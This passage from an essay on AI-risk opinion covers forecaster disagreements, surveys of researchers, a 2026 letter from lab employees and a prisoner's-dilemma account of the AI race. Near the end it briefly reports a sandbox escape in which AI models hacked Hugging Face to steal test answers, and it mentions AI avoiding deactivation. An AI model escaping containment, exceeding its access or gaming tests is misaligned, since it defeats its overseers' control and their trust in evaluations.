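Nearly all of the change in estimates came from the concerned participants, and much of it had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

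Each group understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. Their disagreement was not mainly about the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would do most to bring their estimates together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI systems capable of acting autonomously in dangerous ways, such as avoiding deactivation. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

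The groups differed more about the longer term, including when AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future.

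The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned participants gave 40%. Many sceptics considered their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

The study is strong evidence that people can doubt the risks of advanced AI without being ignorant of the arguments or refusing to consider them. Someone who spends 80 hours on an unpleasant subject and can explain the other side's case isn't avoiding it in any ordinary sense, and the superforecasters didn't have careers in AI to protect. However, the organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, and people with more moderate views might have converged more.

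Pride or loyalty could still have played a part. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from knowing whether their own peers would later change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning members trust would suggest that new evidence had appeared, but it could also reflect a wish to agree with friends.

There is now good reason to rely less on the sceptics' starting assumption that change will be slow. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a web guide, describes a 2025 check on forecasts from an earlier tournament run by the same institute. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that then occurred, and the experts had also expected slower progress. But if short-term results explain so little of the disagreement, fast progress alone won't settle whether AI will escape human control.

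### What researchers say they worry about

AI researchers can seem either alarmed or unconcerned in surveys, depending on the question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the share varied with the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction at all.

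For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in summer 2024 to find out whether a public debate full of extreme promises and threats reflected researchers' opinions. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The survey also included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential threat was not the main answer.

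Both surveys could be right. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because they are sure it is already doing harm. Polls of the public showed the same gap, so the answers don't show how many researchers would dismiss the danger.

The College's survey also predates two years of rapid progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may have become more worried, but the two surveys asked different questions. A person could consistently believe that AI has more benefits than risks and that companies should develop it more slowly.

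Some warnings now come from senior people in the industry. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint warning in September by Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" of rapid self-improvement and urged governments to act.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Two months earlier, employees of the leading AI companies had published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says there is a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

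The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, the day the statement came out. The list had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By mid-September it had 1,386. It is striking that so many people signed, given Jeff Clune's earlier fears for his career.

But the number of signatories overstates how much courage signing took. The statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many of the signatories and said they didn't want a pause. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes an OpenAI statement supporting work on ways to pace AI. An employee whose boss has already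 signed takes little risk by signing too. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) stayed anonymous. Some may have feared trouble at work, while others may have wanted to keep their names off a public website.

The signatories also disagreed with one another, as The Decoder points out. Seventy of them left comments in the copy akrolsmir saved. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". People with strong views were probably more likely to comment, so the other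 1,064 signatories may have felt less strongly.

Several signatories hoped the letter would help people discover what their colleagues already thought. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at rival labs and in rival countries all see that the others want to slow down. Not knowing what others thought also kept Helen and her colleagues talking about the timetable at lunch, and a public list of names is one way to solve that problem.

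A recent event may also have prompted people to sign. Nolan reports that the letter followed a sandbox escape, apparently the one in Engagious' second script, in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. As with Bengio and ChatGPT, a real event seems to have moved people more than another argument would have, though the letter doesn't mention the incident.

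### People who are afraid and keep building

Fear of AI doesn't always lead researchers to stop developing it. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter and resigned in September. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers often choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear. Other researchers have spoken openly about the risk and stayed in their jobs. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high".

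In October 2026, a few hundred AI researchers, executives, activists and politicians met in Berkeley for a conference called The Curve. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) described the mood as warm and sunny on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" just underneath. This is one visitor's impression, and the conference probably attracted worried people, but it fits Coxon's description.

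Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asks why people would build something they think might destroy the world. The usual answer is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this competition to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to slow down. The chance of disaster is 5% if both do, 15% if only one does and 20% if neither does. A company counts a disaster as −100, getting ahead of its rival as +20 and falling behind as −20. The table shows a company's average result in each case.

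| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | −5 | −35 |
| Company races | +5 | −20 |

The company does better by racing, whatever the rival does. If both race, each ends up with −20 when both could have had −5. Someone at either company could therefore sincerely fear the technology, keep building it and ask the government to slow everyone down.

However, the argument works only if the company doesn't consider disaster too much worse than losing the race. If a disaster counts as −1,000, slowing down alone while the rival races gives −170, compared with −200 for racing too. Slowing down is then better whatever the rival does. An executive who thinks AI could kill everyone therefore needs another reason to race, such as a belief that slowing down alone would hardly reduce the danger, or that their company is more careful than whoever would take the lead. Either belief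 could be true, but both are convenient for someone who wants to keep building.

Individual employees face a different choice. If one engineer resigns, the company can usually hire another, so leaving may barely change the risk. Someone who works on safety may reasonably think they can do more good inside. Staying also lets people keep their salary, their colleagues and work they enjoy, and they may not know how much each reason influences them. Swante Scholz still works at Google, but he was clearly not avoiding the thought of the risk when he wrote under the July letter, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

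Researchers could learn more by asking AI company employees whether they would support a binding slowdown that applied to every company in every country. If competition is the only reason frightened employees keep building AI, most of them should support the slowdown. The survey could tell half of the employees that it would halve the value of their shares. If support were much lower in that group, money would be affecting their answers too.
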